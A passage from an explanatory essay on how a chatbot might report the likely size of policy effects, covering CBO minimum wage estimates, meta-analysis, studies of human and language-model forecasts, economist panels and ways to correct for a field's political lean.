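| It fell by more than 15% | 40% | low |

The last two rows differ so much because the police figures and the survey both show a fall, but it is 9% in the police figures and 25% in the survey.

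The causes need a separate answer. In ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026), Adam Gelb, who heads the Council on Criminal Justice, calls the homicide drop "crystal clear" and its causes "about as clear as a glass of milk." He notes that rates are falling in cities with very different leaders, economies and approaches to public safety. The murder rate also fell in both 2023 and 2024, so policies that began in 2025 can't explain the whole decline, though they may have added to it. The decline began under Biden, but that is equally weak evidence that his policies caused it. The national trend also can't show whether the National Guard made Washington safer. A user who wants to know that needs an estimate of what would have happened without the deployment, preferably given as a range of effects.

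## Stating the size of a policy's effect instead of the chance that it works

A user who is told only that a minimum wage rise has a 70% chance of reducing employment can't tell whether the likely loss is a few hundred jobs or a million. An effect-size distribution is more informative because it spreads the probability over every possible size of effect, including no effect and a gain in jobs. The user can then work out the chance of a loss big enough to matter to them.

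### Same sign, different sizes

Economists often measure the employment effect of a minimum wage as an elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in the minimum wage. With an elasticity of −0.10, a 10% rise reduces employment by 1% in the group they are studying, such as teenagers.

Suppose the evidence supports a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of elasticities with a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Zero is 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution has 75% of its probability below that point, so the chance of any job loss is 75%. An elasticity of −0.20 is equally far below the mean, so the chance of a loss larger than that is 25%. An 80% prediction interval runs from −0.29 to +0.09.

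The table compares this distribution (B) with two others for a 10% rise. All the figures are invented.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Any loss | Loss above 0.5% | Loss above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.01 | 0.015 | 75% | under 1% | about 0% |
| B | −0.10 | 0.15 | 75% | 63% | 25% |
| C | −0.10 | 0.40 | 60% | 55% | 40% |

A chatbot that reported only the direction of the effect would say "75% likely to cost jobs" for both A and B, although the effect in A is almost certainly too small to notice. It would also make C sound safer than B, even though C has a higher chance of a serious loss because the evidence is weaker. Similarly, when a panel of economists agrees that a policy would cost jobs, their agreement doesn't show how large the loss would be.

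### The Congressional Budget Office's estimates

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives the US Congress nonpartisan estimates of what bills would do. Its report *The Effects on Employment and Family Income* (2019) covered a plan to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 by 2025. The median estimate was a loss of 1.3 million jobs, with about a two-thirds chance that the change would be between about zero and a loss of 3.7 million. For a $12 minimum, the median loss was 0.3 million jobs and the two-thirds range was zero to 0.8 million, according to Route Fifty (2019), and a $10 minimum would have had little effect.

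Few people who quoted the CBO's job-loss estimate for a $15 minimum wage included the range. The Washington Examiner's *CBO projects $15 minimum wage would cost 1.3 million jobs* presented the median as a flat prediction. The Washington Times (2019) quoted the top of the range, "as many as 3.7 million out of work". A column supporting the increase, the Los Angeles Times' *A strong endorsement of the $15 minimum wage* (2019), emphasised the CBO's finding that most low-wage workers would earn more. HR Dive, a trade publication, gave both the median and the range.

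The bill's Democratic sponsor, Rep. Bobby Scott, also treated an uncertain figure as fixed. His office called the job projections "imprecise" but said that even at face value, the bill would benefit up to 95% of low-wage workers. That percentage matches a loss of 1.3 million jobs among the 27 million workers who might get a raise. A loss of 3.7 million jobs would give 86%.

Two years later, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2021) analysed a similar bill and put the average loss in 2025 at 1.4 million jobs and the median at 1.0 million. The average is higher because very large losses are possible but very large gains are not. The CBO also gave the chances in the middle two rows below. Those in the outer two rows follow from these, because half the probability lies on each side of the median.

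| Change in employment in 2025 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Gain | about 1 in 6 |
| Loss of up to 1.0 million | 1 in 3 |
| Loss of 1.0 to 2.7 million | 1 in 3 |
| Loss of more than 2.7 million | about 1 in 6 |

The chance of some loss was therefore about 83%. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, went further than the CBO in the title of *CBO Restates the Obvious*, which continues "Raising the Minimum Wage Costs Jobs" without expressing any doubt. The think tank added that the loss was 100,000 larger than the CBO's previous estimate, but the estimate rose mainly because the CBO had switched from a median-based figure to an average. Under the CBO's 2019 method, it would have fallen to 1.1 million.

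In *$15 minimum wage would cost 1.4 million jobs*, Mashayekhi (2021) gave single figures for both the average job loss and the number of people the bill would lift out of poverty, which was 900,000. According to a headline in Restaurant Business, both sides said the new numbers proved them right.

### From several studies to one distribution

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies. The common random-effects version assumes that estimates differ because of chance in each study's sample and real differences between the places and policies studied. If study *i* has a standard error of *s*ᵢ and the true effects have a variance of *τ*² across settings, the study's weight is 1/(*s*ᵢ² + *τ*²), so more precise studies count for more.

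Take five invented studies with elasticities of −0.30, −0.22, −0.10, +0.02 and +0.10, each with a standard error of 0.10. The weights are equal, so the combined estimate is the plain average, −0.10. The rest takes three steps:

1. The variance of the five estimates is 0.0272. Sampling error accounts for 0.10² = 0.01, which leaves *τ*² = 0.0172 for real differences between settings.
2. The squared standard error of the average is 0.0272/5 = 0.0054, which gives a standard error of 0.074.
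3. The effect in a new setting is uncertain for both reasons, so its standard deviation is √(0.0172 + 0.0054) = 0.15.

This is distribution B from the first table, though it should be somewhat wider because five studies give only a rough estimate of *τ*². The chance that minimum wage rises reduce employment on average is 91%, but the chance that the next rise does is 75%. With 100 studies that varied as much as these five, the first figure would be almost 100%, but the second only about 78%. A user who asks about a particular law needs the second figure, and a chatbot that gave the first would sound far too sure.

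Publication bias can shift the whole distribution. If journals prefer studies that find job losses, they might reject two studies with results of +0.02 and +0.10. Including those two would move the average from −0.10 to −0.05, the chance of any loss from 75% to 66%, and the chance of a loss beyond −0.20 from 25% to 14%. If journals had instead rejected two studies with results of −0.30 and −0.22, including them would move the average to −0.15. When nobody knows which way journals lean, forecasters should widen the distribution rather than move it.

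In a post on the Congressional Budget Office website, the agency's analysts describe how they estimated the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in affected workers' employment for each 1% change in their wages. Eleven studies gave values from +0.4 to −1.7. The analysts resampled these and other studies to see how much the answer depended on which ones they included, and arrived at a median of −0.25. They also consulted six analyses that allow for journals' tendency to publish statistically significant results.

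The CBO then adjusted the estimate to fit the bill. Employers respond more when a minimum-wage rise is larger, affects more workers, keeps up with inflation or wages, or gives them longer to adjust. In the few studies that measured both short-run and long-run effects, the long-run effect was one to two times as large, with a median of 1.5. Mainly for this reason, the CBO used −0.38 for the $15 option. Estimates for other policies may also need adjusting for scale. *How Do Policymakers Update* notes that pilot programmes often have larger but less certain effects than the versions governments later expand.

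Experts reading much the same literature reached different figures. In a review for the UK government, the economist Arindrajit Dube found a median own-wage elasticity of −0.17 and little difference between the short and long run. On his figures, the elasticity for the $15 option could be less than half the CBO's. In Insider's *CBO letter signals that Bernie Sanders’ minimum wage bill may be able*, he said the CBO was "somewhat pessimistic" and objected to how it had chosen and averaged studies. A review by David Neumark and Peter Shirley gives a median close to the CBO's after conversion to the same measure, but its average is about −0.45, compared with the CBO's −0.29.

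The CBO's own estimate had also changed, from a comparable figure of −0.16 in 2014. In *Low-wage workers will see huge gains from minimum wage hike, CBO finds*, the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, calculated that the 2014 assumptions would have put job losses in the CBO's 2019 estimate at about 700,000 instead of 1.3 million. The institute thought the newer research didn't justify the change. The CBO attributes the change to that research and to the longer period over which employers could respond. A chatbot should widen its range to allow for this disagreement, whichever review it starts from.

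### People expect effects to be too large

When no meta-analysis fits the policy, someone has to forecast the effect, and people tend to guess too high. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalysed five studies in which 640 professionals predicted experimental results. In one study, they predicted that the average nudge would lead gym members to make 2.5 extra visits a week, but the actual increase was about one visit every six weeks. In that study and two others, predicting no effect was more accurate than the professionals' forecasts.

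The largest collection of such forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask people to predict their results before publication. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, with 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger.

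Those findings are compatible with Bowen's. For example, a forecaster who predicts effects of 9 and 3 when the true effects are 3 and 1 is off by 6 and 2. Predicting zero both times would produce smaller errors, 3 and 1, yet dividing the forecasts by three would make them perfect. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts in this way and giving more weight to people with good records.

The more confident forecasters were less accurate, so choosing forecasters by how sure they sound would make the forecasts worse. Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the particular field didn't help. A chatbot that imitates a confident specialist may therefore be imitating a less accurate forecaster.

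### Vivalt's test of AI forecasts

Language models may already do better. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested six models on economics studies whose results first appeared in 2026. She gave each model the plan researchers had registered before reporting their results and asked for an average forecast and a range. The models had no internet access, and each answered only questions from papers released after its training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

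GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, was tested on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome so that results on test scores and spending could be compared. Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported effect.

| Method | Median error (SD) | Average error (SD) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
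| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Always predicting zero | not given | not given | 0.040 |
| Meta-analysis, older development studies | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

The last row isn't a like-for-like comparison. Vivalt took 47 pairs of a policy and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, and predicted each study's result from a meta-analysis of the others. The older studies had larger effects. When she rescaled them to match, the squared error fell from 0.095 to 0.035, and the remaining difference from Astra could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The comparison with the first two rules is more reliable, and five older models also beat both rules on the same 862 questions.

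The models' ranges were mostly reliable. An 80% interval should contain the result about 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the share was between 74.7% and 82.9%. For GPT-5.1, the oldest, it was 65.3%. Wider intervals also went with larger errors, so an interval's width gave some indication of how hard the effect was to predict. These intervals include the sampling error of the future study, so an interval for the true effect should be narrower. The test doesn't measure whether a model can produce one.

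The newest models' forecasts were also only slightly exaggerated. When Astra's forecast was 0.10 SD larger, the reported effect was about 0.086 SD larger. A developer could correct most of the exaggeration by multiplying each forecast by 0.86.

To avoid testing the models on results they had already seen, Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures, including slides and seminar abstracts, and excluded any paper with one. She also prompted the models to report any results they could recall. They reported none for the papers she kept but some for papers she had excluded. With up to half the papers removed, starting with those a model had predicted best, every model still predicted better than the average effect in the remaining papers. Some plans contained findings from a pilot study. Removing the three such papers from Astra's sample cut the questions from 862 to 251 but barely changed the result,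 with squared errors of 0.023 for Astra and 0.038 for the average of other papers. Because those three papers supplied most of the questions, the evidence is closer to 21 independent tests than to 862.

The sample is a poor match for national politics. Of the 39 papers that Vivalt considered before the final screening, 37 used randomised designs. Many tested interventions such as tutoring, job-search help or information campaigns, and few of the interventions had harmful effects, whereas political camps often disagree about whether a policy does harm. The two papers without randomised designs, on school phone bans and on limits to buying sugary drinks with food assistance, come closest to contested policies, but they are too few to show how well the models forecast such policies. The models also had detailed plans, and their forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer. A user's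 one-line question about a bill leaves out most of what such a plan would contain.

### Simulating the people in an experiment

Researchers can also estimate an effect by asking a model to answer as many different participants, with and without a treatment, and comparing the answers. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 this way to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative American samples. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81 across 156 comparisons, a strong result for an old model.

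But a high correlation shows only that a model ranks effects well. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed the data by testing whether each prediction was within 0.20 SD of the human result. GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons, while a constant prediction of zero passed on 72. Zero also passed on 42 of GPT-4's 58. The other 16 are evidence of skill, since a model that ignored the treatment would have had fewer than two such passes by chance.

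The errors were again mainly in scale. GPT-4's raw predictions reduced the squared error by only 10% compared with predicting zero, but rescaling them by a factor estimated from the other experiments raised the reduction to 66%. A correction that works for one model may not work for another. In a separate experiment, a message about public opinion on climate change shifted human participants' beliefs about that opinion by 0.351 SD, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimate of the shift was only 0.065 SD.

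A language model can simulate people's answers realistically and still misestimate a treatment's effect. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small, older language models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries in a climate experiment. The language models' answers were almost as close to the real ones as those from simple statistical models, but their errors in estimating effects were about twice as large. They did worst on outcomes that measured what people did rather than what they believed. Giving them examples of similar people's answers made the simulated answers more realistic but usually made the estimated effects less accurate.

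A language model also has more information about some outcomes than others. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) compared open LLMs with statistical models trained on survey data. The LLMs predicted homeownership about as well as statistical models trained on about 600 people, but they predicted hourly wages only about as well as those trained on 20.

### Small effects in a large economy

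The effects in dispute can be smaller than a median error of 0.053 SD. The CBO estimates that, for a typical past rise, a 10% increase in the minimum wage reduces teenage employment by 0.7% in the short run. If half of teenagers had jobs, that would be a fall of 0.35 percentage points. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome at 50% is 0.5, so the effect would be 0.007 SD, while an error of 0.053 SD would be about 2.7 percentage points. Models may make smaller errors on smaller effects, but Vivalt's averages can't show whether they would get even the sign right here. A slant like the one Lee and colleagues found in some models' predicted signs could also matter more when the effect is close to zero.

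For a national minimum wage, a chatbot should start from a published distribution and adjust it for the law in question, instead of relying on its own forecast. The Congressional Budget Office's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income* describes the agency's interactive tool for this purpose. The tool's default option is an increase to $17 by July 2029.

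A chatbot asked about the $15 bill in 2021 could have answered that it would probably reduce employment, with a median loss of about 1 million jobs, or roughly 0.6% of the total. It could have added that the CBO saw about a one-in-six chance of no loss and the same chance of a loss above 2.7 million, and that Dube's reading of the research implied a smaller loss. Because the losses would fall mainly on low-wage workers, it should also have compared the 1 million with the 17 million people whose pay the bill would directly raise. The loss equals about 6% of that number, which sounds far more serious than 0.6%, so giving only one of the two percentages would favor one side.

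## Expert surveys as a source, and correcting for a field's political lean

The CBO and Dube drew different conclusions from much the same minimum wage studies. A chatbot could avoid choosing between them by looking up what economists in general think, since researchers have surveyed experts on many contested claims. But most of these surveys count how many experts agree or disagree instead of collecting probabilities, and people who think a field leans left or right may not trust its experts' answers.

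### The Chicago panel

The University of Chicago's business school has polled prominent economists on policy since 2011, first through its Initiative on Global Markets (IGM) and now through IGM's successor, the Clark Center. According to the center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, the US and European panels together have more than 80 members. Members respond to each statement with "strongly agree", "agree", "uncertain", "disagree", "strongly disagree" or no opinion. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment.

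The Clark Center's *Methodology* describes two sets of percentages. The unweighted set counts every member equally, including those who don't answer. The weighted set leaves out members who don't answer and gives each vote a weight equal to its confidence rating. Here is an invented poll of ten members:

| Vote | Members | Confidence of each | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 4 | 9 | 40% | 36/60 = 60% |
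| Uncertain | 3 | 4 | 30% | 12/60 = 20% |
| Disagree | 2 | 6 | 20% | 12/60 = 20% |
| Did not answer | 1 | none | 10% | left out |

Only four of the nine voters agree, or 44%, but they are more confident than the others, so the weighted figure is 60%.

### A vote on the $15 minimum wage

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Clark Center asked its US panel whether a $15 federal minimum wage "would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states". Forty of the 43 members voted. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that 50% agreed, 34% were uncertain and 16% disagreed. These are probably the weighted percentages, because the unweighted ones would add up to less than 100%, since three members didn't vote.

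Several members complained in their comments that the statement didn't specify the size of the effect. Abhijit Banerjee asked whether a 1% fall in employment would count as a yes if wages doubled. Judith Chevalier pointed out that the wording was "lower" and not "substantially lower", and that no existing study rules out some effect. Others objected to the phrase "many states".

The Clark Center's 2015 statement, about raising the minimum wage gradually to $15 by 2020, did say that employment would be "substantially lower". Chicago Booth magazine reported that nearly 40% were uncertain and only 5% felt strongly. Richard Schmalensee commented, "Lower, probably; substantially lower, not clear at all." William Nordhaus expected a fall of perhaps 1% or 2%, and his colleagues might disagree about whether that is substantial.

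Since September 2022, the panel's statements have used only two words for the size of an effect. "Substantial" means large enough to make a difference that matters, and "measurable" means the direction is clear even if experts might dispute whether the effect is substantial. These definitions help, but each economist still has to decide how many lost jobs count as substantial.

### Why 60% agreement is not a 60% probability

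Suppose that in the invented poll the members who agree have a credence of 95% in the statement, the uncertain ones 75% and those who disagree 40%. The nine voters' average credence is then 76%. If the credences are 65%, 50% and 10% instead, the average is 48%. The votes and the published figure of 60% are the same in both cases. If every member had a credence of 60%, they might all vote "agree", and the published figure would be 100%.

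The confidence rating is closer to confidence in the evidence than to a probability that the claim is true. An economist who has read every study and found the evidence evenly balanced could reasonably vote "uncertain" with a confidence of 10. The weighted percentage therefore mixes how likely economists think a claim is with how well they think they know the subject.

To get a probability, a survey has to ask for one, about a claim precise enough to be true or false. For example:

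> What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a $15 federal minimum wage would reduce employment among workers under 25 by at least 1% within two years, compared with leaving it at $7.25?

A survey could also ask each economist for the changes in employment they think have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being exceeded. Some surveys already take a similar approach. The survey of 168 scientists about the origin of COVID-19 produced probabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a study that asked leading economists to predict AI's effects on the American economy.

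### Whether confidence weighting helps

Weighting by confidence makes sense if confident economists know more. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed the panel's answers to 80 questions up to October 2012 and found some support for this. Members' average confidence was 6.1. It was about 0.7 points higher on subjects in their own specialty and about 1.2 points higher when the academic literature was large.

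But confidence also varied with where members earned their doctorates, which has little to do with the evidence. Members with a doctorate from Chicago rated their confidence 1.5 points higher than comparable members with one from Berkeley, and those with one from MIT rated it 1.3 points higher. Where an economist studied can therefore affect the weight of a vote about twice as much as expertise in the subject. Chicago has a conservative reputation and MIT a liberal one, so the effect doesn't clearly favour either political side.

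Weighting answers by confidence also gives more influence to people with unusual or strong views. A panel member was about 1 percentage point more likely to reject the panel's consensus for each extra point of average confidence, compared with an average rejection rate of 6%. In a blog analysis of 7,024 votes, pstblog (2016) found that economists were more confident when they chose one of the "strongly" options. Confidence also rose with distance from the panel's median, though 25 votes accounted for most of that pattern.

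Neither analysis tests whether the weighted result is closer to the truth, which would require statements with known answers. The closest evidence is DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding that, among people forecasting research results, those who were more confident were less accurate. A chatbot that quotes the panel should therefore also give the unweighted figures, and treat a large gap between the weighted and unweighted figures as a reason for caution.

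### Agreement among the panel's members

The economists rarely contradicted each other. Gordon and Dahl found that only 6% of answers were "disagree" when the consensus was "agree", or the reverse, and that 32 of the 80 questions had no such answers. This measure is lenient because it doesn't count uncertainty as disagreement. By a stricter measure, 30% of answers differed from the most common one. The economists disagreed less on subjects with a large literature. They were most divided over whether fracking would boost American exports, a subject with little research and no obvious party line at the time.

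They also looked for political camps. On questions where views about market failure or redistribution might matter, they marked the answer most in line with traditional Chicago economics and checked whether some members consistently chose it. The pattern was consistent with chance variation among members who all had the same views (p = 0.70). Pairs of members who had worked in Washington for different parties were no more likely to disagree than other pairs.

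This is good evidence that the panel wasn't divided into two parties, at least in 2012. It can't show whether the panel as a whole leaned one way, because members who all had the same lean would also agree with each other.

### How far academic fields lean

In a 2016 study, Mitchell Langbert, Anthony Quain and Daniel Klein looked up the voter registrations of 7,243 professors at 40 leading American universities and found 11.5 registered Democrats for every Republican. The ratio was 4.5 to 1 in economics, 8.6 in law, 17.4 in psychology, 20 in journalism and 33.5 in history. Nearly half of the professors had registered with neither party or couldn't be found in the records.

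A survey by the Employment Policies Institute, a group that opposes minimum wage increases, had a milder partisan imbalance, with about three Democrats per Republican. Of the 197 economists surveyed, 35% were Democrats, 46% independents and 12% Republicans, according to the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank.

José Duarte, Jarret Crawford and colleagues gave reasons to worry about such figures in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (2015). They argued that when nearly everyone in a field shares a political outlook, researchers build their values into their questions, avoid topics that might give unwelcome results, and are not critical enough of findings they like. One of their examples was a study that measured "denial" of environmental problems partly by whether people disagreed that a major environmental catastrophe was coming soon, even though someone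 can doubt that prediction without denying a fact.

Dozens of researchers replied. Benjamin Hilbig and Morten Moshagen objected that a majority of Democrats doesn't establish a bias to the left, since American Democrats are close to the centre by the standards of other rich democracies. Hans-Rüdiger Pfister and Gisela Böhm proposed using more varied materials in experiments instead of recruiting researchers with more varied politics. The party figures show that a slant is possible, but not whether researchers' politics change their results, or by how much.

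### Economists' politics and their estimates

Zubin Jelveh, Bruce Kogut and Suresh Naidu tested whether economists' politics correlate with their published results. They trained a program on the papers of economists whose political donations or petition signatures were public, then used it to infer other economists' politics from the phrases in their papers. In *Political Language in Economics*, they report that economists' inferred politics correlate with the size of the effects they publish. One such effect is how much top earners' reported income falls when their tax rate rises. The optimal tax rate for these earners would be 84% using the most left-wing estimate and 58% using the most right-wing one.

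A correlation like this doesn't show whether the economists' politics or their findings came first. Economists who keep finding that taxes discourage work may move to the right because of what they found. Economists on the left and right may also study different countries, periods or taxes. To separate these explanations, researchers have to record economists' politics first and then give them all the same data.

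### Seventy-three teams with the same data

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. All the teams received the same international survey data and immigration figures, covering 31 countries. The organisers promised every researcher co-authorship whatever the result, so nobody gained by finding something striking.

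The teams produced 1,253 statistical models. About a quarter showed immigration significantly reducing support, 17% showed it significantly increasing support, and the rest showed no clear effect. The teams reached 89 conclusions, as some teams gave two. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12. The organisers recorded 107 decisions the teams made, but those decisions and the researchers' characteristics together explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates.

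In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) replied that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one, because the data included different measures of immigration and six policy areas. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for healthcare. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had meant to recreate an ordinary research situation, in which scientists have a hypothesis and some data that look suitable. Engzell's point explains some of the spread, but it doesn't make a single team's estimate safer to rely on. Users who ask whether immigration undermines the welfare state also rarely say which measure or policy they mean.

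### The dispute over the teams' politics

Breznau and colleagues found no association between researchers' attitudes to immigration and their results. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the experiment in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and found one. The earlier analysis compared teams while holding their research designs constant. If politics affects results by influencing which design a team chooses, holding design constant removes that effect from the comparison.

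Before the experiment, the researchers said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration and 9 as anti-immigration. The pro-immigration teams' average estimate was +0.014 and the anti-immigration teams' was −0.019, where a negative number means immigration reduces support for social policies. After adjusting for academic discipline, skill, experience and team size, the gap grew from 0.033 to 0.085, which is about the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates. Five design choices, including which countries to include and whether to count all immigrants or only recent arrivals, accounted for 68% of the adjusted gap.

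Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, dispute this. They say that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, and that the effect is no longer statistically significant once those teams are included. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a Stats and Society blog post that agrees with them, attributes the exclusion to the adjustment for discipline, which compares teams with similar academic backgrounds. Each of the four teams was alone in its category, so it had no other team to be compared with. The post also notes that the link between politics and results appears only after this adjustment.

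Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is false and that they see no reason to change their conclusions. In the preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that their critics have rechecked more than ten studies and found every one fragile. That might be a reason to examine the critics' methods, but it doesn't show that the four teams should be excluded from the comparison.

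Each side has also run many alternative models. Borjas and Breznau found an effect of ideology, significant at the 10% level, in 88% of 883 models. Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of 84 models. Like the teams in the experiment, the two sides reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

The effect depends on how four teams are grouped, so it is weak evidence of bias. The result isn't good evidence that bias is absent either, because nine anti-immigration teams are too few to detect anything but a large difference. It is also unclear which result a pro-immigration researcher would want. A commenter on the blog post points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare programmes.

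### Whether slanted findings replicate less

Replications offer a different test, because repeating an experiment comes close to showing whether the original finding was right. In 2020 Diego Reinero, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues, including Crawford from the Duarte paper, examined 194 psychology articles whose findings other researchers had tried to replicate. Doctoral students and members of the public from across the political spectrum rated how liberal or conservative each abstract was. Liberal findings replicated about as often as conservative ones, whatever the raters' politics. The team found modest evidence that findings that slanted strongly in either direction replicated less often.

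A field's language can be slanted even when its results are reliable. *Datasets from a research project examining the role of politics* documents a project in which thousands of people rated how social psychology abstracts portrayed liberals and conservatives. The abstracts described conservatives more negatively than liberals. Scientists who forecast the result got the direction right but overestimated the difference.

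Together, these tests don't justify routinely discounting findings that favour the left. The replication study gives some reason to be less certain about politically charged findings on both sides, but replication can't show which questions researchers in a field never study.

### Four ways to correct for lean

Suppose 100 experts give their credence in a claim that the left would like to be true. The 80 who lean left average 70% and the 20 who lean right average 40%. The raw mean is

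0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%.

The simplest correction gives each political group half the weight, which makes the mean 55%. Each right-leaning expert then counts four times as much as each left-leaning one. This is reasonable if the two groups are equally well informed and politics biases their estimates by the same amount in opposite directions. If one group is better informed, the correction gives too much weight to the other. The correction also requires a definition of balance. A 50–50 split reflects the United States' two-party system and leaves no obvious place for the independents who made up nearly half of the Employment Policies Institute's sample.

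Another approach treats lean as a multiplier on the odds, which is the same as a shift in log-odds. The left-leaning experts' odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the right-leaning experts' are 40 to 60, or 0.67, so the two differ by a factor of 3.5. If politics pulls both groups equally far in opposite directions, the odds without any lean are √(2.33 × 0.67) = 1.25, a probability of 55%. If only the left-leaning experts are biased, the probability is 40%, and if only the right-leaning experts are, it is 70%. The survey can't show which of these is right, because it measures the gap between the groups but not how much each group contributes to it.

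A track record could show how much to correct the experts' odds. Suppose that on earlier claims with known outcomes, left-leaning experts' odds for left-friendly claims were 1.5 times too high, and right-leaning experts' odds were too low by the same factor. Dividing the left-leaning group's current odds of 2.33 by 1.5 gives a corrected probability of 61%, and multiplying the right-leaning group's odds of 0.67 by 1.5 gives 50%. The mean over all 100 experts is then 59%. The remaining gap between the groups may reflect real differences in what they know, so there is no reason to remove it.

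A chatbot could instead ignore the experts' politics and give more weight to studies that make bias difficult. In a preregistered study, researchers commit to an analysis before they see the results. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design the test together. Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for more diverse viewpoints in universities, cites Borjas and Breznau's findings as support for such collaborations, although their experiment didn't include any and the findings are disputed. Preregistration still lets researchers choose different analyses at the outset. For that reason, results varied widely even though Breznau and colleagues made the teams submit their plans before running their models.

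The last option is to leave the estimate alone and widen the range around it. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* describes methods for reporting how much a result varies across defensible analyses of the same data. In an invented example, a single study finds an employment elasticity of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.05. Taken at face value, this implies a 98% chance that the minimum wage reduces employment. If estimates from other reasonable analyses of the same data have a standard deviation of 0.10, the total standard deviation is √(0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.11, and the chance falls to about 81%. A meta-analysis of studies by different teams already includes some of this variation, so adding the full amount would count that part twice.

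### Testing the correction

A field may lean politically because of its evidence. If one party rejects a well-supported finding, the scientists who study it may come to prefer the other party, and people who reject the finding may be less likely to enter the field. For example, reweighting a survey of climate scientists to match the electorate's politics would lower the estimated probability that human activity is warming the planet, even though the evidence had not changed.

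Checking whether experts accept conclusions their own side dislikes helps to distinguish evidence from political loyalty. In 2012, only 2% of the Chicago panel agreed that rent control had made affordable housing more plentiful and better over the previous three decades, while 81% disagreed. Rent control is more popular on the left, so a profession with several Democrats for every Republican was willing to reject a left-friendly claim. That makes it harder to dismiss the profession's left-friendly conclusions as politics.

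Someone correcting a survey can also choose the method that gives the number they want. In the invented survey, they could get 40% by trusting only the right-leaning experts, or keep 64% by saying that the field's lean follows the evidence. A developer can prevent this by choosing one rule before seeing any answers, applying it to every claim and publishing the uncorrected figure alongside the corrected one.

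The rule must work the same way for groups that lean right, as a panel of police chiefs or petroleum engineers might. If 80 right-leaning experts average 30% on a left-friendly claim and 20 left-leaning experts average 60%, the raw mean is 36%, and the balanced mean, which weights the two sides equally, is 45%. A developer who corrects sociologists' estimates but not those of right-leaning groups would introduce a directional error.

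Where outcomes are known, evaluators can check whether a correction helps. If the raw mean is 64% and the balanced mean 55% on each of many left-friendly claims, the balanced figure has the better average Brier score only if fewer than 59.5% of the claims, the midpoint, prove true. With 100 claims, the share that prove true has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too large to separate 55% from 64% reliably. With 400 claims, it is about 2.5 points, which is small enough to do so. The evaluator would have to repeat the check on right-friendly claims. No one appears to have published such a test for expert surveys on policy.

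Until someone does, a chatbot should report the groups separately and make only a small correction. For the invented claim, it could say that the experts' average is 64%, with 70% among those on the left and 40% among those on the right. It could then give its own probability as about 60% and say that anything from 45% to 70% is reasonable. For the right-leaning field, where the raw mean is 36%, the same approach gives about 40%, with a reasonable range of 30% to 55%.

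## Forecasters and prediction markets as reference points

Most expert surveys collect votes such as "agree," which can't be scored the way probabilities can. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets produce probabilities for political questions that later have clear answers, so we can judge from their records whose probabilities to trust. A chatbot could quote those probabilities, or its developer could copy the best forecasters' methods.

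### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that American liberals and conservatives made very different predictions about the Soviet Union. Liberals feared that Ronald Reagan's confrontational policies would strengthen hardliners in Moscow, while conservatives doubted that the Soviet system could reform itself. When Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms, which few on either side had expected, both sides said events had proved them right. Tetlock therefore decided to collect predictions precise enough that events could clearly show them to be wrong.

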